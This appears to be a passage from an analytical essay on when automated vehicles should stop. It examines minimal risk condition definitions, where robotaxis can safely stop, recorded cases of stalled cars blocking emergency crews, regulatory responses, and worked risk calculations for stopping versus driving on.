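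So the stop has to reduce the risk, but not to any particular level. Suppose a car with a failing sensor has a 1 in 50 chance of crashing if it drives on, and a 1 in 200 chance if it stands in its lane until help comes. Stopping removes three quarters of the risk and meets the definition, but a fleet that made 1,000 such stops a month would still have about five crashes a month. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, noted that an earlier edition of J3016 gave no criteria for deciding whether a particular stop is acceptable, and the 2021 definition doesn't add any.

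It also counts only crashes. A car blocking the exit of a fire station may be very unlikely to be hit, but it could delay a fire engine. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, refers instead to the risk of "a collision or other loss", which could include the harm from that delay. Premise 4 covers everyone affected, so it requires the broader wording.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) defines the minimal risk manoeuvre, which has no entry in J3016, as the manoeuvre an automated system makes during the fallback to reach the minimal risk condition. It is a last resort, meant to stop the car in the "safest achievable way". That usually rules out slamming on the brakes, and the car may break traffic rules to do it, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving on its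 own.

Some stops that look the same to a bystander fall outside this definition. If a total power failure disables the automated system, a separate function of the vehicle may still bring it to a controlled stop. Engineers call this a failure mitigation strategy. ISO also treats a temporary stop, such as waiting for conditions to change, as part of normal driving if the car is still within its operational design domain. It isn't clear whether this covers a car that waits in the road for a remote assistant's answer. If the car drives on once the answer arrives, its operator could call the wait a temporary stop, however long it lasted, and the requirements for minimal risk manoeuvres would not apply.

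### From the traffic lane to the car park

Stopping safely is itself a driving task. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British standards body BSI, defines fallback as the process that delivers "the full function of the dynamic driving task" when the automation stops operating. Where the car is going to stop determines how much of that task it has to perform.

The two simplest manoeuvres in ISO 23793-1 are the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). In a straight stop the car brakes along a straight line, while in an in-lane stop it also steers to follow its lane, which matters on bends. At 65 mph, a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared travels about 140 metres before it stops. On a gentle freeway curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, a straight path of that length ends about 140² / (2 × 1,000) = 10 metres to the side of the lane, or nearly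 three lane widths. At 25 mph the car needs only 21 metres to stop, so it drifts by about 2 metres even on a much tighter bend with a radius of 100 metres.

Moving out of traffic requires more. The Consortium's paper says that a car can park outside the driving lanes only if it still has enough steering, braking, propulsion and ability to detect and respond to objects. Ranked roughly from worst to best, the usual stopping places make these demands:

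| Where the car stops | What it must perceive | What it must judge |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane, straight stop | Its own motion and anything directly ahead | How hard to brake with traffic behind |
| In the lane, following it | The lane as well, from markings or a map | Whether a spot further on, past a bend or junction, would be safer |
| On a narrow shoulder | The shoulder's width, objects on it, and traffic or cyclists in between | Whether sticking out into the lane is worse than filling it |
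| On a wide shoulder | Much the same, often across several lanes | Whether it can cross those lanes, and whether others need the shoulder |
| In a car park | Everything on the way there | Whether it is fit to drive that far, and whether it may stand there |

The order can change with the circumstances. A 2-metre-wide car on a 1.2-metre shoulder sticks out 80 centimetres into the lane, and an approaching driver may think it is safely off the road. A wide shoulder is usually better, but ISO defines a shoulder as a place that may be used both by vehicles with problems and by emergency vehicles bypassing congestion, so a car stopped there in a traffic jam can obstruct an emergency vehicle.

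Sometimes the car should stop where it is. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium lists a broken axle, several sensors that contradict each other, and a flooded road with no usable shoulder as cases. In slow traffic, a car running on reserve power may be unable to reach the edge of the road before the power runs out. In FAME's example, a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might stop immediately, whereas a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might go to the hard shoulder. Moving aside can be the worst choice, as when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

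Engineers therefore have to add the risk of reaching a place to the risk of standing there. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles*, a guide to choosing manoeuvres and stopping places, considers both with the aim of minimizing the overall risk. A simple version of the sum is

total risk = m + r × t,

where m is the risk of the manoeuvre, r is the risk per minute of standing, and t is the number of minutes until help arrives. Take some invented figures, in crashes per 100,000 stops. Stopping in the lane has m = 1 and r = 2, and crossing to the shoulder has m = 10 and r = 0.2. The totals are equal when 1 + 2t = 10 + 0.2t, or t = 5. The lane is the better place for a wait of under five minutes, and the shoulder for a longer one. If a damaged camera raises the risk of crossing to 50, the lane remains better for up to 27 minutes.

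So the best stop depends on how quickly help will come, which means premise 4 can't be assessed separately from premise 3. A company could send its cars the expected waiting time, and a car could use that number without understanding anything about the scene. Estimating m and r is harder because they depend on what is around the car.

### Walker Smith's floor

Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the best stop the automated system can manage with whatever faults it has. The expected minimal risk condition is the stop a working system should achieve, given the state of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.

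If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. If the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may still be the best it can do. But Smith would call this a failure of the automated system, because the vehicle could still move and the shoulder was free. At a minimum, he requires a car to stop outside any active travel lane unless the surroundings, or some part of the vehicle other than the automated system, prevent it.

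He argues that without a minimum standard, the levels of driving automation would no longer be distinct. Level 3 requires a person to be ready to take over when prompted, while level 4 requires the system to be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If that condition is whatever the system can manage, any system that can stop will always reach it. A car that stops in the fast lane whenever its driver fails to respond would then qualify for level 4, and no systems would be left at level 3.

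J3016 is inconsistent about whether stopping in the lane counts. One note says that a minimal risk condition may involve stopping within the current travel path. Another describes a level 3 system that can reach the condition only when there is a clear shoulder beside it. If stopping in the lane counted, that system could reach the condition without a shoulder. Smith's floor would fit the second note. It would also remove a perverse incentive in the current wording, which lets a company lower the standard its cars have to meet by omitting a backup power supply.

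Smith concedes that it is hard to say where the automated system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator might belong to either. Manufacturers would have a reason to dispute the dividing line, because it would determine whether a stop in a lane was a failure or the best anyone could expect. His proposal also doesn't rank the places outside the lane, so a car that blocks a fire station's driveway could meet its minimum standard.

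After the power cut, Smith applied the argument to cars that wait for remote advice. He writes that a car belongs in level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label. He adds that he doesn't know what Waymo's system does while it waits.

A company could reply that a J3016 level reflects the manufacturer's design intent, so an occasional bad stop doesn't change the level. Smith accepts that a failure need not mean the label is wrong. But this reply is weak for Waymo's checks at dark signals, because the company designed the cars to request them. Level 3 doesn't fit well either, because it requires a person who is ready to take over the driving, and Waymo's assistants only give advice. The argument is more convincing as a reason to doubt the level 4 label than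 to apply the level 3 one.

SAE International does not appear to have revised the definition since April 2021, though Smith warned that the term might soon become "mitigated risk condition". A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving now uses that wording. According to the United Nations (2026), the countries concerned received the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

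"Mitigated" is less misleading than "minimal" because it doesn't suggest that the remaining risk is small, but neither term sets a minimum level of safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance under which the requirements specify when a car must reach the condition, but not how or where. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the draft's reporting rules, points out that manufacturers don't have to report a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. A regulator could therefore receive a record with no failures from a fleet that regularly stops in unsafe places.

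### Leaving the stopped state

Most research on these manoeuvres ends when the car comes to rest. Kröger and Brettin examine what happens next for privately owned cars, and they sort the reasons for stopping into three groups because the way out depends on the cause:

- driving failures inside the operational design domain, such as a fault in the power supply or a long loss of the radio connection;
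- reaching or exceeding the limits of the domain, for example when the driver doesn't take over in time;
- events that the design didn't consider, including combinations that nobody imagined and hazards more severe than the engineers had assumed.

EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after the system's self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. This works well for a power supply fault, which the car can test for, but badly for novelty. If a car stopped because it could not interpret a scene, and the scene hasn't changed, a self-check will find every component working and the cause still present, so a person has to interpret the scene. If the stop was a false alarm, there was never a cause to remove, but a person still has to establish that.

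Under German rules, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes for returning to traffic. In Switzerland, if the system can't drive away by itself, only a driver on site may move the car. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for removing a car whose fault persists, or for dealing with a car that has partly failed, for instance by losing its backup power. The operator has to decide whether the car should stay, rejoin traffic or move to a better place, often using data from the same sensors and software that led to the stop.

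Once a car has stopped, both moving it and leaving it there can be dangerous. If it is in a motorway lane, the operator has a strong reason to get it to the shoulder, but the connection may drop halfway, or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move. If it is on the hard shoulder, rejoining the traffic can be more dangerous than staying, even when the reason for stopping, such as rain, has gone. A car that pulls out from a standstill into a 65 mph lane and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared needs almost ten seconds to match the traffic. In that time, a vehicle behind it travelling at a constant 65 mph gets about 140 metres closer. On a 25 mph street, the vehicle behind would get only about 21 metres closer before the car matched its speed.

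Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may face two unacceptable options, staying in a dangerous place or making a dangerous move. Their evidence is limited. They worked through five causes of stopping in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and the risk levels in their diagrams are illustrative. But the dilemma follows from the definition, which requires choosing the least risky option even if none is good.

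One suggested remedy is that a car shouldn't drive where it couldn't stop acceptably, which resembles the rule Brettin and colleagues proposed for remote help. Another is to let the car continue a little further with reduced abilities and stop in a better place. This takes longer than stopping immediately, and the car has to be fit to drive for the extra time.

### Choosing the refuge beforehand

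Engineers can survey the streets, mark bays and car parks where a stationary car is in nobody's way, and store them in the map, so the car doesn't have to work out what makes a good refuge. If there is a marked place every 200 metres, a car at 35 mph is never more than about 13 seconds from the next one. To get there, it has to follow the lane, watch for other road users and check that the space is empty, which it does on every ordinary trip. The engineers supply the understanding when they make the survey, as the designers of the railway signals did. Under these conditions, premise 4 can hold even if the car cannot identify why it had to stop.

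The method depends on the car still being able to drive those 200 metres. If it flagged a problem because its cameras may no longer be reliable, it has to use those same cameras to find the bay. Even with every sensor working, a car that misreads a police cordon may stop in an empty bay inside it.

Neither a survey nor a list of places where a car must not stop can show who will need a place on a given night. Firefighters may want the marked bay for their hoses, for example. If no siren or official closure warns the car, it has to work out what the people nearby are trying to do to choose a good stop, which is part of the understanding that stopping was supposed to make unnecessary.

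## What stalled robotaxis have cost, and what is set against it

A robotaxi that stops in the wrong place can hold up an ambulance, whatever caused it to stop. But the cause matters when judging the strategy of stopping when uncertain, because at least one of the largest stoppages was not caused by an unfamiliar scene.

### Sorting the stops by cause

On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, reportedly because of a system failure. On 4 July, some robotaxis in San Francisco ran out of charge during gridlock. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists traffic disruptions during the city's fireworks among Waymo's difficulties there. Better perception would not have prevented stops caused by a system failure or an empty battery.

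| Why the car stops | Example | Premises it tests |
|---|---|---|
| It is unsure about the scene | Waits at dark signals in the San Francisco power cut | All four |
| It loses a system it depends on | Wuhan, March 2026 | 3 and 4 (help in time, safe stopped state) |
| Its battery runs out | San Francisco, July 2026 | 3 and 4 |
| Somebody stops it on purpose | Traffic cones on hoods, 2023 | Mainly 2 (halts worth their cost) |
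| A check on the car itself raises a false alarm | Pony.ai test car, 2021 | 2 and 4 |

Only stalls caused by uncertainty about the scene test the whole strategy. Stalls with other causes are still evidence of how a stopped car affects a street and how long it stays there.

A hundred cars that stop at once are much harder to clear than a hundred that stop on different days. If a recovery crew needs 30 minutes per car, ten crews take five hours to clear them all, and the average car blocks the road for 2 hours and 45 minutes. If the same 100 stops were spread over a month, one crew could usually reach and move each car within half an hour.

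A waiting car also uses energy. If its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, a car with 9 kilowatt-hours left can wait three hours for a street to clear. After that it needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, includes the last two causes. In 2023, activists immobilized driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. If a car stops for anything unusual, anyone who can create something unusual can stop it, and a lower threshold for stopping makes this easier.

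In October 2021, the driving system of a Pony.ai test car shut itself off after a false alarm, and the car crashed into a street sign within 2.5 seconds. The system's diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. Even a false alarm can be dangerous if the system can respond only by shutting off.

### Emergency crews in San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco's complaints date from 2022 and 2023. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. The authority cited 911 calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. The stops seemed to last from minutes to hours, and the reported ones were concentrated downtown, at intersections and on streets with public transport. The authority thought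 most stops went unreported, because few people are out late at night and many would not think of calling 911 about a stationary car.

Some of the conflicts came from cars that missed a danger and kept driving, and others from cars that stopped in a bad place. Kerr (2023), in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*, describes an empty car approaching a large fire near Golden Gate Park while police were closing off the area. The Hustle's *Where there’s smoke, there’s an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire* repeats a list of incidents from the Los Angeles Times. One car drove through emergency tape into downed electrical wires, and another entered a fire scene and parked on a hose. Cars also forced a fire engine to back up and take another route, and twice blocked a firehouse driveway.

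In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to operate commercially around the clock. Within days its cars stalled at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend or revoke a permit but could not impose anything milder, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

The best-documented recent case occurred during the emergency response to a shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, in which a gunman killed three people and injured 15. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* describes a bystander's video of a Waymo, on its way to pick up a rider, stopped across a street as an ambulance tries to pass. The ambulance driver had to look for another route, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A police officer spoke to the company through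 the car's speaker system, and the car was out of the road within two minutes of the officer's arrival.

An onlooker in the video says that this is why there shouldn't be self-driving cars. The ambulance service's spokesperson, Captain Christa Stedman, gave a milder account. She confirmed that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance", but said that crews train for such cases and that the delay had no significant effect on patients or the wider response.

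Both accounts can be right, since the car blocked the street but there was another way round and an officer nearby. The two minutes are counted from the officer's arrival, so they don't include the time the ambulance had already waited. Clearing the car also took an officer's time at the scene of a mass shooting. In its statement to the Tribune, Waymo gave no reason for the stop, so outsiders can't tell whether the car stopped because its software was uncertain about the scene.

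That spring, fire and police chiefs told federal regulators about stalled robotaxis and blocked fire stations. The conflicts continued into the autumn. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) describes a hotel guest's video from 14 September in which an empty Waymo blocks a fire engine trying to enter the hotel's driveway until a human supervisor steps in.

### What publicised cases can establish

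Tandon and colleagues list 11 publicised incidents from 2022 to 2026 and sort them by which part of the driving system seems to have failed. Perception detects what is around the car, planning chooses a path, and control carries it out. Most incidents get two labels. Control appears in seven, planning in six and perception in five.

The researchers assigned the labels from news reports and public records, which rarely reveal what the software computed. They labeled one 2023 incident, in which about ten robotaxis stopped simultaneously in San Francisco's North Beach, as a control failure. Ten cars stopping together suggests a shared cause, but a bystander couldn't tell a lost connection from a faulty command. A car that stops suddenly may have planned badly or responded correctly to an obstacle it falsely detected.

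The sample is also small and uneven. Five of the 11 entries come from a single legislative hearing, one concerns a food-delivery robot, and some cover many events, such as San Francisco's complaint about repeated stops in travel lanes. In at least four entries, movement caused the problem. One car drove away from police officers who had stopped it, and another dragged a pedestrian after stopping.

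News reports also overrepresent halts that do harm. If 9,900 of 10,000 halts merely delayed a passenger, 90 prevented a crash and ten blocked an emergency vehicle, the ten would make the news but the 90 wouldn't, because a prevented crash leaves nothing to film. Tandon and colleagues use their table of publicised cases to argue that cars need to recognize officers and follow their instructions. The Austin case supports this, since an officer was standing beside the car. Such a table can show that a type of failure happens, but not how often halts do harm or whether they prevent more harm than they cause.

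### Looking for a rate

A rate requires a count of stops and a count of trips or miles. California now has two official counts of stops, with different definitions.

San Francisco's transport agencies, SFMTA and SFCTA (2023), supported a proposal to make companies report unplanned stops every month, including those that end in a minimal risk condition. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* adopted the proposal with changes. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* sets out the resulting rules, which require quarterly reports of "stoppage events", in which a car is stopped when it should be moving. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of every report it has filed since the new template took effect in January 2025, and the commission redacts those fields while it reviews the claims.

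The California DMV's count began in 2026 and is narrower. It covers "vehicle immobilizations", which are stops in an active traffic lane after which the driverless car cannot continue and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for the first quarterly reports. For each case, the reporting template records how long the car stood there and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or a fire station, stopped on rail tracks, or was one of several cars.

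A stop counts as an immobilization only if a person has to move the car. In the power cut, people had to retrieve Waymo's cars after about 4 percent of the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so the rest would not count. Nor would a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes and then drives off on a remote assistant's advice. The Austin stop would be hard to classify even with a video. The Texas Tribune reports that the officer took over the car and drove it into a garage, which would make it an immobilization. Axios reports that the car drove away after the officer had talked to the company, in which case it might not count.

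A partial rate can be worked out for one quarter. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a third-party summary of the filings, gives 3.9 million trip requests to Waymo in California in the last quarter of 2025, of which the company fulfilled 95.5 percent. That makes about 3.7 million trips. The power cut fell in the same quarter, and its stops alone come to

1,593 / 3.7 million ≈ 43 per 100,000 trips.

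The retrievals come to about 1.7 per 100,000 trips, compared with 7.1 collisions and 13 complaints per 100,000 trips in Robotaxi Tracker's figures for the quarter. There were about six times as many stops on a single bad day as collisions in the whole three months. This comparison exaggerates the problem because some of those stops were ordinary waits in traffic, but it also understates it because it leaves out stops on the other 91 days.

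The city of Austin has logged 230 issues with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and ignored police directions. The list doesn't adjust for the number of trips and covers only self-driving cars, so it can't show whether they obstruct emergency crews more or less often per mile than human drivers do.

### How regulators responded

NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless-car developers on 8 July about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Its examples were cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency calls this a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when a system works as designed but that isn't enough. It adds that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

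That sentence matters for the strategy because it limits what a company may treat as novel. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars still serve over half a million trips a week. If even one trip in 10,000 passes an active emergency, the cars would pass at least 50 a week. A company with that many encounters can't plausibly call a fire scene unforeseeable, and it can collect enough examples to train its cars on them. But the details of each scene would still vary, and the letter gives no count of incidents to show how well the cars already cope.

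The letter promised meetings with developers by the end of July, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency had also begun work on performance standards. These would govern how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that the agency announced a consortium at the end of July to gather data for the standards over three years.

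The same package helped the industry grow by letting Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports. Mondaq also describes a bill in Congress that would require emergency hotlines and enforceable performance standards. The Department of Transportation's September strategy creates no binding obligations, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). For now, the federal threat is enforcement under existing powers. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator said he would use those powers if the interference continued.

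California's rules are more specific. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to staff a dedicated emergency line so that somebody who knows the car's situation answers within 30 seconds. This should be fairly easy to do, although answering the call doesn't move the car. Even on the day of the power cut, dispatchers called Waymo only 31 times, so a few people reserved for the line could have answered every call.

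*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that when emergency officials close an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. This rule does little about a car that has already stalled there.

Police in California can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" to a manufacturer when its car breaks a traffic law. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice has no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV would do with it. Experience in Austin suggests that ordinary fines would not do much either. The school district's police there gave Waymo 25 tickets for illegally passing school buses, and the company paid each one on time, but its cars kept passing buses illegally.

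The DMV's new intermediate powers probably matter more. It can now limit a company's fleet, or the hours, roads or weather in which it operates, without revoking its permit. The November ban on Waymo's freeway driving was one such restriction. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the ban lasts until there is enough evidence that the cars can operate there safely.

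The freeway ban is a penalty for failing to stop, while the immobilization reports list cars that stopped too often or in the wrong place. If Waymo lowered its thresholds for stopping to address the ban, it could expect more immobilization reports. Only better detection or better stopping places would reduce both problems.

Texas has banned cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. State rules due to take effect at the end of May 2026 require companies to obtain authorization before carrying passengers. Companies must also certify in writing that their cars can obey traffic law and submit a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. China halted new permits after the Wuhan stoppage.

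California cities have no authority over robotaxis either. In September, San Diego's council passed a resolution asking the state for more local control and urging companies to keep out of bike lanes. Waymo called the resolution premature and said it had trained nearly 300 of the city's first responders, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). A Waymo backed through the crossing gates at a trolley station, and in November members of a transit board committee cited this as another reason for local oversight.

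### The crash record

The strongest defence of robotaxis is that they crash much less than people do. Waymo claims that its cars, when driving with no one at the wheel, have had 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), a Streetsblog USA opinion piece in favour of stricter standards, cites this finding as meaningful progress.

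By these figures, robotaxis would have 5 serious crashes, 18 with injuries and 32 recorded by police for every 100 of each kind that human drivers would have. The first two figures come from the company itself, so the institute's finding in the same direction is valuable, even though it measures something different.

Comparisons like these divide crashes by miles and compare the result with a human rate for similar driving. The human rate is the less reliable of the two. Drivers often don't report minor collisions, while robotaxi companies have to report theirs, which makes robotaxis look relatively worse. But a fleet that avoids difficult roads or bad weather will look better than drivers who go everywhere, unless researchers choose the benchmark to match.

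Serious crashes are also rare enough that chance can affect the measured reduction. If robotaxis had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40, the measured reduction would be 95 percent. But a 95 percent confidence interval for the robotaxis' underlying average runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 82 to 99 percent, a large improvement even at the low end. With ten times the mileage and 20 crashes against an expected 400, the range would narrow to between 92 and 97 percent.

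Claims about deaths are harder to support. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution told The Texas Tribune in March that the fatality rate of autonomous vehicles was already much lower. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have fewer than two over the 170 million driverless miles that Waymo's data covered by May. A fleet exactly as dangerous would have had about an 18 percent chance of having none.

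Raw crash totals are weak evidence for or against the safety of robotaxis. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California in 2026, up to 19 November, but Waymo also runs by far the largest driverless service in the state. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

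### Why the crash record can't isolate stopping

Even a perfect comparison with human drivers would measure the whole car, so it couldn't isolate the effect of halts. A robotaxi doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, and its sensors cover every direction at once. Any of these could account for much of the difference. A fleet with 20 crashes where human drivers would have 100 has 80 percent fewer crashes. Its ordinary driving might have reduced the number to 30, with halts preventing another ten, or to 15, with badly placed halts causing five more.

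The Assembly's paper cites research that found that 58 percent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Human drivers following too closely may have caused many of them, but autonomous cars braking unexpectedly would produce the same pattern. NHTSA investigated complaints that Cruise's cars braked hard inappropriately, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

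California now requires reports of hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for half a second. The reports must include the type of object the car reacted to, so they could show how often cars brake for nothing. But the requirement applies only to vehicles with testing permits, so it leaves out the commercial service that provides most of the rides.

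To isolate the effect of stopping, a company could set slightly different stopping thresholds on randomly chosen cars and compare their crashes, delays and obstructions over many millions of miles. It could also replay each halt in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the car had driven on, though the simulator may be least accurate in the unfamiliar scenes where the answer matters most. Companies already collect the data for both studies or could easily do so, but outsiders cannot run either one.

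The crash figures also leave out most of the harm robotaxis do by stopping. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death is counted in the hospital's statistics. Streetsblog makes the same complaint about blocked bike lanes and emergency crews. A fleet could therefore look safer in the published comparisons by stopping more often, even if it did more harm overall.

### Whether a lower total risk is enough

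Robotaxis might still have a much lower net risk even if every halt were counted. Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen object that a lower net risk doesn't establish that a company may shift risk from some people onto others.

In an invented city of a million people, traffic seriously injures 500 residents a year, or 50 in every 100,000. Robotaxis reduce this to 400, but their halts delay ambulances and seriously harm ten patients, so the total is 410. If every resident is equally likely to be among those ten, each resident's risk falls from 50 to 41 in 100,000. But if all ten come from a few nightlife districts with 50,000 residents, where the cars crowd together late in the evening, the halts add 20 in 100,000 to the risk there. These residents' risk then rises from 50 to 60 in 100,000, while everyone else's falls to 40.

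Defenders reasonably reply that human driving also endangers people who never agreed to the risk, including pedestrians, and that human drivers block ambulances too. Fewer crashes also mean fewer emergency calls, which leaves more ambulances free. In the example, delaying a safer technology until it harms nobody in a new way would leave another 90 people a year seriously hurt. Most people are pedestrians, passengers and patients at different times, so they share both the gains and the losses.

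The reply succeeds where the risks are spread around and avoiding the new ones would mean losing the benefits. Many of the halts on record don't meet the second condition. A company can keep its cars out of a firehouse driveway with a list of addresses, and answer a dispatcher within 30 seconds by reserving a few staff. It could do both without giving up any of the reduction in crashes. The law already requires human drivers to move out of an ambulance's way, even if they have gone twenty years without an accident. People who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail, as NHTSA's letter notes.

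## Settings where stopping is itself unsafe

A robotaxi that must not block a firehouse driveway can usually stop a little further down the street, but a machine in the air, on a railway line or halfway through a job may have no acceptable place to stop nearby. In those cases, whether premise 4 can hold depends on what happens if the machine takes no further action.

### Passive safety and backup actions

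A state is passively safe if doing nothing keeps it safe. A book lying on a table is passively safe, unlike one balanced on a fingertip. Sha's monitor uses the state s and command u. Control engineers also include outside disturbances w, such as a gust of wind or another vehicle, so the next state is f(s, u, w). Let S be the set of states in which the machine harms nobody. Formally, a state is passively safe if a machine that starts there and sends no commands stays in S under every disturbance the engineers expect.

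Other states are safe only while the machine keeps performing a known backup action b, such as balancing or circling. A set C inside S is invariant under b if

f(s, b(s), w) is in C for every s in C and every expected w.

Sha's R, the set of states in which the simple controller can keep a machine stable, is a set of this kind. In a passively safe state, b is to do nothing, so a dead battery or a crashed computer can't interrupt it.

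A parked car with its brake on stays still, but a powered aeroplane cannot stay in the air forever, whatever is done, because its fuel only decreases. A well-trimmed aeroplane can fly level for a while with nobody at the controls, and an autopilot can circle for longer, but both use fuel. With three hours of fuel, an aeroplane can stay up waiting for advice for at most three hours minus the time it needs to land.

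Passive safety also depends on the surroundings. A parked car is passively safe in a parking bay but not on a level crossing, where a train could hit it. The words "stable, stopped" in J3016's definition describe only the car.

| Setting | If the machine does nothing | Time before harm | Nearest passively safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a parking bay | It stays there | No limit | The bay |
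| Car in a fast lane | Another vehicle may hit it | Seconds to hours | A refuge or an exit |
| Car on rail tracks | The next train may hit it | Until the next train | A few metres to the side |
| Aeroplane in flight | It comes down | Seconds to hours | Standing on a runway |
| Two-legged robot | It falls over | About a second | Sitting or kneeling |
| Half-finished software change | Old and new parts may conflict | Seconds to days | The complete old or new version |

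### Ten minutes in a motorway lane

Highway engineers can build more safe places to stop, so that a car has less far to drive to reach one. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues propose two kinds for motorways in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*. An emergency refuge lane is a space for several cars beyond the hard shoulder. A safe harbour is a parking area away from the main carriageway, at an interchange. García and colleagues assume that an impaired car would drive along the hard shoulder to a refuge lane at no more than 30 km/h. In their trials, people drove three ordinary cars into a space behind a parked one, so the results show how much room a car needs but not whether an impaired automated car could get there.

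Having room for several cars to pull over matters because one storm can stop many at once. Tandon and colleagues list a case in Austin where several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

Where there is no refuge and no usable shoulder, a car has to choose between standing in its lane and driving on. Suppose a robotaxi loses part of its sensing two miles before an exit. It can stop and wait ten minutes for help, or drive to the exit at 25 mph with its hazard lights on. Take these invented figures:

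- Ten vehicles a minute use the lane, at 65 mph.
- One driver in 10,000 fails to avoid a stationary car, and one in 20,000 fails to avoid a car moving at 25 mph.
- With its reduced sensing, the robotaxi causes a crash of its own once in 1,000 miles.

If the robotaxi stands still for ten minutes, 100 vehicles come up behind it, and the risk of a collision is 100/10,000 = 1 percent. Driving to the exit takes 4.8 minutes. Vehicles catch up with the moving robotaxi at only 40/65 of the rate, so about 10 × 4.8 × 40/65 ≈ 30 reach it. The risk from those vehicles is 30/20,000 = 0.15 percent, and the robotaxi's own driving adds 2/1,000 = 0.2 percent, for a total of 0.35 percent. A rear-end collision would also have a closing speed of 40 mph instead of 65, and about 38 percent of the energy.

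| Assumptions | Stand for ten minutes | Drive to the exit |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.0% | 0.35% |
| A tenth of the traffic | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| Sensing so poor that the car crashes once in 100 miles | 1.0% | 2.1% |

Driving on is better in the first case, but standing still is better in the other two. With the original figures, standing still would also be better if help came within three and a half minutes.

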